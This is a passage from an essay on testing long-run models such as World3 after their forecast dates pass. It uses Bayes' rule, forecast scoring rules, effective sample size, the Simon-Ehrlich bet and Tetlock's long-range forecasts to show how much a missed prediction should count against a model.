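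Both sides agree that emissions will be lower but disagree about what they would have been without the warnings, so temperature data cannot settle the dispute. Governments clearly adopted some of the policies in response to warnings, and subsidies helped make solar panels cheap, but governments also wanted secure energy supplies and new industries. The new scenarios don't provide a baseline because, as Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* explains, they no longer include a world without climate policy.

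Correcting for inputs solves part of the problem. Hansen's Scenario B, for example, had too many halocarbons, partly because the 1987 Montreal Protocol slowed their growth. Governments signed that treaty after scientists warned of damage to the ozone layer. Hausfather and colleagues used the actual forcing, so they could judge the model's physics without requiring it to predict the treaty or any other response to a warning.

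This works when people respond by changing one of the model's inputs. Suppose the owner of 100 goats reads a forecast that the herd will grow by a fifth each year and reach 173 in three years. He sells 40 in the second year and ends up with 125. Sales are an input, so a modeller can enter the 40 and rerun the model. The rerun also gives 125, which supports the model's assumptions about births and deaths.

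Now suppose he keeps some of the males apart instead, and births fall from 30 to 15 per 100 goats. The herd reaches only 116. Births are endogenous, so the model should have produced them itself. If the modeller enters the recorded births and deaths, the rerun will match the herd exactly, but this no longer tests anything that was in doubt, because any model that adds and subtracts correctly would also match.

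Births, investment and resource use are all endogenous in World3, so most responses to its warning would change the relationships that produce them. A modeller could represent the new behaviour by changing parameters, but would then have to show that the new values came from independent measurements and not from a search for a better fit.

Even a rerun with the actual inputs tests a model only under the conditions that occurred. If emissions stay low, nobody will observe how the climate responds to high ones, although physicists can study the same processes at lower levels of warming. World3's collapse mechanism is harder to test this way. If people used resources so sparingly that extraction never became expensive, a rerun could match every curve without testing the part of the model that causes the collapse.

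## What a missed date says about the structure

When a date passes without the expected downturn, defenders of a long-run model often reply that the date was never part of the model. Lane (1995), in *The Folding Star*, a review of how system dynamicists test their models, put the position briefly. The models produce "insight, not foresight", so nobody should test them on point predictions. Written out as an argument, the defence runs:

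1. The model makes claims only about structure.
2. Structure does not fix dates.
3. Therefore a missed date is no evidence against the model.

Both premises are defensible in some form, but the conclusion does not follow from them.

### Does the model make claims only about structure?

Olaya (2014) makes the boldest case for this view in *The Scientist Personality of System Dynamics*. He argues that system dynamics is closer to engineering than to science. Its practitioners design policies, plans and organisations to improve a particular situation, so he calls questions about predictability and confirmation "truly irrelevant". A consultant who gets a factory to adopt a steadier hiring rule has succeeded if the swings in employment shrink, even if the model could never have predicted when the next layoffs would come.

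But engineers also depend on claims about the world. An engineer who shuts down a boiler to prevent it from bursting has to believe that it would burst if it kept running. Someone who uses World3 to argue for limits on industry likewise has to believe that collapse is likely without them. The rough date matters too, because a collapse in 50 years could justify sacrifices that a collapse in 5,000 years would not.

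Other defenders claim less. Lane, in *Should system dynamics be described as a 'hard' or 'deterministic' systems approach?*, holds that the field offers "not prophecies but Popperian predictions", meaning conditional ones. Such predictions can fail, so on this view the models do more than describe a structure. Barlas and Carpenter (1987), in *A Fundamental Philosophy of Science Question and Validation of System Dynamics Models*, require each equation in a valid model to make causal sense and the model's overall output to agree with the available data. Wrong output therefore counts against a model even by the standards of people who build such models.

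A defender could answer that "output" here means the pattern of behaviour, not the dates. Sommer, who criticised Forrester on other points, thought it reasonable to ask a model only for patterns if the aim is to improve a system. That standard works for a repeating cycle, but World3's overshoot happens only once. Until real industrial output falls, the data can show only that the fall has not happened yet.

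### Not fixing a date is not the same as allowing any date

A system's structure alone does not determine when events happen. Two copies of Forrester's factory model that differed only in their random noise drifted apart, and a tenfold uncertainty about a resource shifted its projected exhaustion date by 55 years. Lane adds that a system's structure only partly determines what people do.

A structure can make some dates more likely than others without determining the exact date. Suppose a goat mates in October. Pregnancy lasts about five months, so she should give birth in March. Her owner cannot predict the exact day, but if she still has no kid in June, he will conclude that she was not pregnant.

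A resource model works in the same way. Suppose a modeller in 1970 is sure that use will grow by 4 percent a year, but knows only that the stock is between 250 and 2,500 years' supply. Suppose also that the modeller thinks equal ratios equally likely, so a stock of 250 to 500 years is as probable as one of 500 to 1,000. By the depletion formula, the resource runs out by 2050 if the stock is below 588 years' supply. The chance of that is

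ln(588/250) / ln(2,500/250) = 0.37

The chance that the resource has run out is zero until about 2030 and reaches 100 percent in 2085. This modeller has narrowed down when the resource will run out without naming a single date. For World3, someone could count how many of the million random runs by Heath and colleagues had peaked by a given year.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a person's confidence in a claim:

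confidence after = confidence before × chance of the evidence if the claim is true / overall chance of the evidence

Take an overshoot model and a rival in which growth slows smoothly, and start with 50 percent confidence in each. Suppose the overshoot model implied a 20 percent chance of a downturn by now, and none has come. The chance of seeing no downturn was 80 percent if the overshoot model is right and 100 percent if the rival is right. Confidence in the overshoot model becomes

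0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

Confidence would fall to 29 percent if the model had implied a 60 percent chance of the event happening by now, and would stay at 50 percent if it had implied no chance.

Downturns can also have causes that neither model contains. The table includes a further 5 percent chance under each model that a war or a pandemic would have caused one by now. This does not change the middle column, because it lowers the chance of seeing no downturn by the same proportion for both.

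| Chance of a downturn from overshoot by now | Confidence in the model if none came | Confidence in the model if one came |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% | 83% |
| 60% | 29% | 93% |

The modellers' defence is correct in the top row. If a model ruled out an early downturn, continued growth doesn't count against it. But that growth doesn't support the model either, because the rival implied the same growth. An early downturn would not have supported the model either, since the model ruled one out. A modeller therefore cannot cite decades of growth as evidence for the overshoot and also say that decades without an overshoot are irrelevant.

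How much a missed date should count against a model depends on what the model implied, and critics have not always checked. In *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes counts *The Limits to Growth* among failed forecasts. She says it predicted that major shortages would make commodity prices soar by the end of the twentieth century, but most prices fell. Low prices are fair evidence against anyone who expected ores to run short by then, as the book's list of mineral lifetimes encouraged some readers to do. But World3 contains no prices, and industry is still growing in 2000 in the standard run, so the years up to 2000 belong in the top row for that run.

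Readers of the standard run's graphs put its industrial peak between about 2010 and 2020, so the growth of world industry in 2024 and 2025 is evidence against that run. It is much weaker evidence against the version with twice the resources, where industry peaks between about 2025 and 2035.

A modeller could avoid most of the loss of confidence after a miss by making the forecast date vaguer. If a downturn were equally likely at any time in the next 1,000 years, the chance of one in the first 50 would be only 5 percent, and a miss would lower confidence from 50 to 49 percent. But a forecast that vague gives people little reason to act now.

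A forecast's conditions also affect how much a miss counts against the model. Suppose the model implied a 60 percent chance of a downturn if certain trends continued and no chance otherwise, and the trends were equally likely to continue or stop. The overall chance of a downturn was then 30 percent, and a miss lowers confidence in the model from 50 to 41 percent. If it turns out that the trends continued, confidence falls to 29 percent. If they stopped, it returns to 50 percent, provided that the stop itself does not favour either model. The modeller can therefore defend a miss by showing that the conditions did not hold, but this requires evidence other than the missing downturn.

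### Which assumption was wrong?

A forecast depends on a structure, parameters and inputs. If the forecast fails, at least one of these was wrong, but we cannot tell which by logic alone. Barlas and Carpenter point out that someone can therefore always keep a theory by saying that the other assumptions did not hold.

Sometimes this is right. Oreskes gives the example of Copernicus, who proposed in the sixteenth century that the earth circles the sun. If it does, the stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers looked for this shift, called stellar parallax, and did not find it, so many rejected his model. But they had assumed that the stars were fairly near. The stars are so far away that nobody could measure the shift until the 1830s.

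*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) cites a review of five groundwater models whose forecasts researchers checked against what later happened. None had predicted accurately. Such models typically failed because the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen a change in outside influences, such as the climate. Only a misunderstanding of the system counts against a model's structure.

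We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a missed date should lower confidence in a model's structure and how much in its assumed resource stock. Suppose the 50 percent confidence in overshoot is split equally between a version with a small resource stock and one with a large stock. Suppose also that no downturn has occurred, though the small-stock version implied an 80 percent chance of one by now and the large-stock version implied no chance.

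| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot, small stock | 25% | 6% |
| Overshoot, large stock | 25% | 31% |
| No overshoot | 50% | 63% |

The missed date counts mostly against the small stock, and the large-stock version has become more likely. But it also counts somewhat against the structure. Total confidence in overshoot has fallen from 50 percent to 37.5 percent because half of the original confidence rested on the version that failed.

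### When a later date is honest

The evidence suggests that a modeller should respond to this miss by adopting the larger stock, and so a later date, but also by becoming less than 50 percent confident in the overshoot. Each further miss should lower that confidence again. If the modeller gives a 60 percent chance of a downturn in the next decade, assuming the overshoot is real, and repeats that forecast after each miss, confidence should fall from 50 percent to 29, then 14, then 6. With a 20 percent chance each decade, three misses would lower it only to 34 percent.

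A later date is also more credible if evidence other than the missed forecast supports the reason for the delay. Geologists, for example, can measure newly found ore without knowing when anyone expected industry to peak. Lyneis's team likewise forecast a later peak in aircraft orders because of leasing companies, whose role the manufacturer could confirm. The 2023 recalibration of World3, which moved the peaks of food and population a few years later, has weaker independent support because its new parameter values came from fitting curves to data.

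The revised claim must also be testable. Copernicus's defenders could say that the stars were too far away for anyone to see them shift as the Earth moved. This protected the theory, but it also implied that a good enough instrument would detect a shift, and eventually one did. "Collapse will come later than we thought" can't be tested until the modeller says how much later, or what people should see in the meantime.

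The philosopher Imre Lakatos described this problem for science in general. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members have decided not to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. He thought these adjustments were healthy if they led to new predictions, some of which came true, and a sign of decline if they only explained failures away.

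Saleh (2000), in *The Hard Core of the System Dynamics Research Programme*, applied this idea to the field and listed six core assumptions, including that accumulation is the fundamental process in nature and that the causes of a solvable problem lie within the system that has it. None of the six mentions resources, pollution or overshoot. A system dynamicist could therefore give up World3's account of the world economy and keep the whole method, so any protection the hard core deserves does not extend to the claim that industry will collapse.

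There is no agreed point at which postponement becomes unreasonable. Oreskes and colleagues note that scientists routinely modify models to fit awkward data, and that philosophers still debate when scientists should stop. The Bayesian calculation doesn't set a point either, because confidence falls a little with each miss. People who started with different levels of confidence will give up at different times.

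### Why a good fit cannot single out a structure

After moving a date, modellers often recalibrate, and the model then fits the data again. This fit proves little. Oreskes and colleagues think that no model of a natural system can be verified, meaning shown to be true, because such systems are open to influences that the model leaves out.

Their example is a promise: "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." If it rains and the speaker is out, the promise may have been sincere but incomplete, because it made no allowance for a death in the family. If the speaker is at home working, that does not show that it is raining, since people also work at home on sunny days. Concluding that a model is true because its output matches the data is the same mistake.

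Different models can fit the same data. Suppose a herd of goats grows by 20 percent a year. One model has 30 births and 10 deaths a year per 100 goats, and another has 25 births and 5 deaths. Both predict the same herd size every year, so records of the herd's size can't show which is right. But if a vet halves the death rate, the first model predicts growth of 25 percent a year and the second 22.5 percent. After three years, a herd of 100 would reach 195 in the first model and 184 in the second.

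If the true rates are 30 and 10, the second model's two errors cancel out. Oreskes and colleagues warn that modellers often cannot tell when this has happened.

Holding back some data helps less than it should. Hydrologists sometimes calibrate a model on one part of the record and test it on the rest, which they call verification. The model usually fits the rest poorly, so they adjust it again, and the verification becomes more calibration. Oreskes and colleagues suggest calling the result "forced empirical adequacy". In her later essay, Oreskes compares unlimited calibration to the work of ancient and medieval astronomers, who kept adding small circles to the planets' orbits until the predictions were accurate. This hid their basic error of placing the earth at the centre of the universe.

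Confirmation, unlike verification, is a matter of degree. Each match between a model and the data makes the model somewhat more probable, and matches of different kinds add more support than the same number of one kind. Bayes' rule gives the same result, but it also implies that a match supports a model over a rival only if the match was less likely under the rival. World3's fit up to 2000 therefore supports it over a simple exponential curve, but not over a model in which growth levels off.

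Oreskes and colleagues write that if two models produce the same results, people can choose between them only on grounds such as simplicity, elegance or personal preference, but this is true only if the models agree about everything that anyone can observe. The two models of the herd agree about its size but not about the number of kids, so the owner can choose between them by counting the kids in spring.

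### Prediction or realism

Economists and system dynamicists have disagreed about what makes a model good. In a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions and that its assumptions need not be realistic. Barlas and Carpenter recount his example of an expert billiard player. An observer can predict the player's shots by assuming that the player solves the equations for the paths of the balls, even if the player knows no mathematics.

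There is a good case for this view. All models simplify. World3, for example, represents every ore and fuel as one resource. Rejecting models for being unrealistic would therefore rule out all of them. Failed predictions are one way to find out which simplifications do harm. They can also expose a causal story that is wrong even though everyone involved finds it plausible.

The economists Richard Cyert and Emile Grunberg replied that Friedman's rule, taken literally, would have people accept hypotheses without examining them. They thought anyone who assumes the billiard player knows advanced mathematics is unwilling to study how he makes his decisions. How he decides matters when conditions change. If the table has a faster cloth, a player who solves equations needs only the new friction figure, while one who plays by feel will miss for a while. New policies change conditions too, which is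 why system dynamicists want a model to produce the right behaviour for the right reasons. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin objected more broadly that if prediction were all that mattered, horse-race tipsters would be scientists and evolutionary biology would not be a science.

The two views are closer than they look, because Friedman accepted predictions about past events that nobody had yet observed as well as predictions about the future. By that standard, a claim about the count of kids in spring is a prediction, as is a claim about how much capital mining companies will turn out to have used last year.

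Bayes' rule also takes account of both, since evidence that a model's causes are realistic raises confidence in it before any forecast date arrives, and the outcome then changes that confidence. Suppose independent studies of a model's equations have raised confidence in it to 90 percent. The model implied a 60 percent chance of a downturn by now, and there was no chance of one if the model was wrong. If no downturn came, confidence falls to 78 percent. For someone who started at 50 percent, it falls to 29 percent. A system dynamicist with good evidence for the structure can therefore reasonably remain fairly confident after a miss, though less so than before.

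### Making models easier to refute

Sommer thought Forrester's remarks about validation left the topic "in danger of erosion" because they gave no way to tell good models from bad ones. Some of Forrester's colleagues wanted system dynamics models to be easier to refute, and in 1980 Bell and Senge published a paper proposing methods for this. Lane reports that Bell and Bell, in a related paper from the same year, considered refutation a suitable standard for the field because causal models offer "clear test points".

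Any equation in a causal model can be wrong, so the model's builder can help critics by stating what each equation rules out. For a model like World3, the builder could publish a range for every important parameter, the evidence for that range and the measurement that would show it to be wrong.

The builder can also predict the order of events, which can be tested without a date. In the standard run, extraction takes a growing share of industrial capital before industry declines. If industry declined while extraction still took only 5 percent, the model's explanation would be wrong, whatever the year.

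Such a sign can be stronger evidence than the absence of the collapse itself. Suppose extraction has an 80 percent chance of taking more than 10 percent of capital by a certain year if the overshoot model is right, and a 20 percent chance if the rival is right. If the share stays below 10 percent, confidence in the overshoot model falls from 50 percent to 20 percent. A missed downturn would lower it slightly further, to 17 percent, if the downturn also had an 80 percent chance under the model. But its chance by that year may be much smaller. If it is 20 percent, as in the earlier example, a miss lowers confidence only to 44 percent.

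The opposing view also has to make predictions that could fail. In *All Models Are Wrong*, Sterman objects to economic models that assume infinite resources, perfect markets and cheap substitutes, because these assumptions make the effects of depletion "untestable". An economist who says that a substitute will always arrive in time, without naming a resource or a date, is as hard to refute as a modeller who says that collapse will come eventually. Sterman treats what substitutes will cost, and whether they will arrive before depletion does harm, as empirical questions. If the price of a metal rose for decades while mining companies spent heavily on exploration and no substitute appeared, an economist who had expected one should lose confidence too.

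## Scoring forecasts that take decades to resolve

People can revise their confidence in a long-run model only when results come in, and a claim about 2072 may produce none for decades. The obvious substitute is to check old forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past forecasts of ten years or more for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to rely on such long-range forecasts. He learned very little from them.

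Many long-range forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, someone predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Precise forecasts could also be hard to check. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources for the actual number disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

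Forecasters also rarely stated their confidence, which matters because being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50 percent confidence but a bad one for someone who claimed 90. Hardly any forecasts came with a baseline, such as an extension of the existing trend, so Muehlhauser could not tell which had been difficult. As far as he could find, nobody connected with the best-known studies had ever gone back to check the forecasts.

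World3's runs have most of these faults, though the team did not offer them as forecasts. The graphs have no vertical scales, probabilities or baseline. Turner checked the runs, but he had to choose which data to use and how much error to accept when he already knew the outcomes.

### The Brier score

Forecasters who give probabilities can get a score. The most common is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the probability they gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For a forecast of 90 percent:

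The event happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
The event does not happen: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 percent has an expected score of 0.21 if they say 70 percent. If they say 90 percent, it rises to 0.25, no better than always saying 50.

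A forecaster's score on one question is weak evidence of skill. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70 percent of the time. One forecaster knows this and always says 70 percent, while another always says 50. The worse forecaster will score better on a single question 30 percent of the time, but over 60 independent questions, the better forecaster will have the better overall score about 94 percent of the time.

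A single world model cannot supply 60 independent questions about collapse. A modeller who gave a 70 percent chance that world industry would peak by 2040 would get one score, in 2040. The modeller could instead ask about eight variables in each of 30 years, which makes 240 questions, but most of them would be nearly the same.

### How little a smooth series proves

World population in 2001 was almost the same as in 2000, so a model that was right about one year was bound to be nearly right about the next. Statisticians measure this overlap with the effective number of observations, which is how many independent values would carry as much information about the average. If neighbouring values have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation fades by the same factor with each further year, then N values are worth roughly

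N × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Thirty yearly values with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring years are therefore equivalent to 30 × 0.1/1.9, or about 1.6, independent values. Collecting data more often does not help. Monthly figures for the same 30 years would give 360 values, but the correlation between neighbouring months would be about 0.991, so they would still be equivalent to about 1.6 independent values.

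The formula is an approximation for long series, and an exact calculation for 30 values gives 2.3. Climate scientists use such a number when they compare averages. Zwiers and von Storch call it the "equivalent sample size" in *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean*. For comparing a forecast series with an observed one, the xskillscore software guide *Effective sample size* replaces ρ with the product of the two series' ρ values. If both are 0.9, 30 pairs of values are worth about 3.1 independent pairs.

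This makes chance matches much more likely. Between two unrelated series of 30 independent values, the correlation typically differs from zero by about 0.18. With only 3.1 effective values, it differs by about 0.56. So a model's ups and downs could have a correlation of 0.5 with the real ones by chance. The usual formulas for margins of error don't account for this because they assume independent values. *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data* (Zięba, 2010) reviews the formulas that should replace them.

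These calculations apply to fluctuations around a fixed average. Population between 1970 and 2000 had a strong trend and no fixed average, so 1.6 is an illustration, not a measurement of Turner's data. Smooth data can still establish a trend. In a teaching example, *Accounting for Autocorrelation* estimates that a temperature series rose by 0.21°C per decade, with a corrected margin of error of 0.15°C. The temperature was rising, but the data were consistent with rates from 0.07°C to 0.36°C per decade. Similarly, 30 years of data can show that industry is growing but may not distinguish between two models that both predict growth.

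The same problem arises across variables. *The effective number of spatial degrees of freedom of a time-varying field* (1999) describes how to count the independent values in a map of measurements, where neighbouring places tend to vary together. World3's variables are linked too. If eight variables had a correlation of 0.7 with one another, they would count as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.7), or about 1.4 independent ones. Eight good matches are therefore far fewer than eight separate successes, though Turner saw the links as a strength because a flaw in one sector should spread to the others.

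### A bet on five metals

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon made a bet over a single ten-year period to settle a disagreement about structure. Ehrlich thought population growth would make resources scarcer and much more expensive. Simon thought high prices would lead people to use less, recycle, look for new supplies and invent substitutes, until prices fell again. In system dynamics terms, Ehrlich described a stock that runs down, and Simon described a balancing loop.

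Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the basket cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. All five metals became cheaper. According to Human Progress' *Luck or insight*, the basket's real price fell by 36 percent and Ehrlich sent a cheque for $576.07. The cheque was for more than 36 percent of the original $1,000 because it was in 1990 dollars, and consumer prices had risen by nearly 60 percent.

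Ten years may be too short to show whether resources were becoming scarce, though many people took the result as proof that they were not. New mines take years to open, so a balancing loop of Simon's kind should make prices swing, and a decade may cover only part of a swing. Prices also respond to wars, recessions and cartels. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) found that nickel and chromium would have been more expensive if the bet had ended in 1989. It also found that, across each metal in each decade since 1900, the two men would have won about equally often.

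In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) reran the bet between Simon and Ehrlich for every starting year from 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of the time. Human Progress repeated the exercise with prices divided by workers' hourly pay and found that Simon would have won most of the time.

| Study | Prices compared with | Windows | Ehrlich wins |
|---|---|---|---|
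| Kiel and colleagues | Consumer prices | 99 of ten years | 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | Consumer prices | 84 of 25 years | 59.5% |
| Human Progress | Hourly pay | 110 of ten years | 45.8% |
| Human Progress, without war years | Hourly pay | 73 of ten years | 30.1% |

The number of windows is misleading because they overlap. For example, 1980–1990 and 1981–1991 share nine years. Only ten separate decades fit between 1900 and 2000. If each were a coin toss, Ehrlich would win six or more 38 percent of the time, so a result of about 60 percent is weak evidence for him.

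Combining the metals in a basket also favoured Ehrlich. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, each man wins one metal. But $200 of each, $400 in total, is now worth $500, so Ehrlich wins the basket. This may partly explain why he does better in the study by Kiel and colleagues than in the metal-by-metal count.

Dividing metal prices by wages changes the question. If, after inflation, metal prices rise by 50 percent and wages double, metals have become more expensive compared with other goods, but a worker can earn them in less time. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the bet used only the first. Leaving out war years is harder to defend. The contract's war clause applied only if the United States was at war on one day in September 1990. Human Progress also counted the War on Terror as a war, which presumably removed much of the commodity boom after 2000, and the ten years to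 2008 were Ehrlich's best in the whole record.

Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, found that an index of 42 commodity prices was lower in 2024 than in 1980, although copper and chromium prices were higher. He concluded that the winner of the bet depends on which years and commodities are compared. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, analysed the bet as an investment and concluded that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chose his portfolio carefully.

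Our World in Data sides with Simon because of the price record over the whole century. The world now mines 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel, yet their prices have changed little. That is good evidence that supply has kept up so far, but weaker evidence against World3, in which extraction stays cheap until nearly half the resource is gone. Meadows similarly wrote about the bet that prices are a poor measure of physical scarcity until late in depletion. If she was right, we can't use past prices to decide between the two views without an estimate of how much is left in the ground.

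Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on a second bet. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered one on a list of other indicators, but Simon refused. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, found that the measurable indicators favoured Ehrlich and Schneider over the first decade. Kirchner notes that the measures of human welfare Simon preferred improved significantly, so each side could have won a bet on its own terms.

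### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence about long-range judgement in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, which scores many forecasts made decades earlier, by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each of about 20 countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also gave probabilities for 40 possible changes to national borders.

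Tetlock and colleagues compared them with a baseline that gave every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries that actually changed. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the baseline was hard to beat. These are the average Brier scores:

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
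| Nuclear weapons: baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists had half the baseline's error. On average, they gave a 72 percent chance to changes that happened and 9 percent to changes that did not. On border questions, specialists did no better than non-specialists. The forecasters' advantage over the baseline on these questions shrank from about 36 percent at ten years to 12 percent at 25. Long-range forecasting is possible for some questions, but expertise does not guarantee it.

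The scores rest on thousands of individual forecasts but few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so much of the specialists' success came from a handful of good guesses about them. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-changing variables to give the forecasters a chance, and many questions were easy, such as whether Sweden would build a bomb. The study therefore cannot show how well people forecast the long-run future in general.

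Its questions about nuclear war are closer to the problem of scoring World3, because they concern a disaster that has not happened. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the risk of nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent, and the others put it at 13 percent. No war came, so the specialists scored better, but that doesn't prove the risk was low. Even if the true risk had been 5 percent every year, there would have been a 28 percent chance of 25 years without a war. Similarly, a forecaster who gives collapse a zero chance every year gets a perfect score until one happens.

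For such events, Tetlock and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If a disaster occurs, a person who gave it 1 percent scores 4.6 and one who gave it 10 percent scores 2.3. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.81, a much smaller difference. The logarithmic score penalizes false reassurance more heavily but, like the Brier score, can do so only after the disaster has occurred.

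Forecasts of the same event over different periods can be checked for consistency before they resolve. If the risk of an event is constant, a 10 percent chance in five years implies 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, in 25 years. Most forecasters who began at 10 percent or more raised their figures too little for later deadlines. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. The formula does not apply to World3, because its risk of collapse is not constant, but a modeller's probability that industry will have peaked by a given date must still be at least as high for any later date.

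### Agreeing on the terms

Meadows also described a $100 bet that the climate scientist James Hansen won when 1990 set a temperature record. The loser, Hugh Ellsaesser, paid but kept his opinion and said Hansen had "lucked out". To avoid this, Tetlock and colleagues suggest that opponents design the test together and state in advance how likely each result is on their view and how much it would change their minds.

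To test World3, a modeller and a critic could first publish the exact program and parameters they will use. They would then define "collapse", for example as a fall in industrial output of at least a third within 20 years, and state the order of events in the standard run, in which extraction costs rise, then industry declines, and population declines later.

The modeller would give probabilities for time windows rather than a single year. For example, the share of random runs in which industry has peaked by 2035 could serve as the forecast probability of a peak by then. Using this share assumes that the model's structure is right and its parameter ranges are realistic, so the modeller may want to adjust the figure before committing to it.

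They also have to agree on data, since the choice of carbon dioxide baseline alone decided whether the standard run met Turner's limit for pollution. No agency publishes the share of the world's industrial capital used for extraction, so they would need a substitute, such as the share of investment that goes to mines and oil wells. A rule for recognising a peak would also help. They might count one only when the five-year average of industrial output has stayed below its high for ten years. This would delay the result, but it would prevent a temporary drop during a pandemic from being counted as a collapse.

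The critic should name a simple baseline at the same time. For population it could be the UN's main projection, and for industrial output per person it could be the average growth of the past 20 years. The critic should not choose the baseline later, because some simple line will usually fit well in hindsight, as the straight line for population did.

### Scoring the signs

Signs that should appear before the collapse give earlier results, provided the model and the baseline disagree about them. Here is how three might turn out in 2040, with invented probabilities and outcomes:

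| Sign by 2040 | Model | Baseline | Happened? | Model's score | Baseline's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction takes over 10% of industrial capital | 80% | 20% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Food per person is below its 2025 level | 60% | 20% | No | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Industrial output per person is below its 2025 level | 50% | 10% | No | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The separate rows are more informative than the averages, which are almost equal. In this example, the model's projection that extraction would become expensive was correct, but the economy withstood the higher costs better than the model implied. A critic would then ask whether World3 exaggerates the effect of extraction costs on the rest of industry. For the yearly curves, Theil's decomposition can likewise separate a steady bias from a wrong trend.

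Three linked signs are still too few to establish skill. The modeller could get more by testing the account of depletion on many ores and oil regions, with a separate forecast for each. This would be more like Tetlock's list of countries than a forecast for a single world. The forecasts would not be fully independent, because a recession or a boom in China moves many metal prices together. In the bet, all five prices fell.

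When a deadline arrives, the modeller should also rerun the original program with the actual inputs, for the same reason that climate scientists correct old projections for actual emissions. The two sides need to list those inputs at the start. The list could include war deaths, but not births or investment, which World3 has to calculate itself. Both scores are worth publishing, because the original score is useful to people who relied on the forecast, and the rerun to people who want to know whether the model's structure was right.

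A modeller may recalibrate at any time, but the new version should get its own entry in the record and be scored only on data from after its release. The old version stays in the record and continues to be scored. For example, someone who looked only at Warm's 2026 refit of World3 would see a forecast industrial peak that is due about now, so the forecast has not yet failed. The full record shows that the forecast peak has moved by roughly 15 years since the 1972 book, though the early graphs are hard to read.
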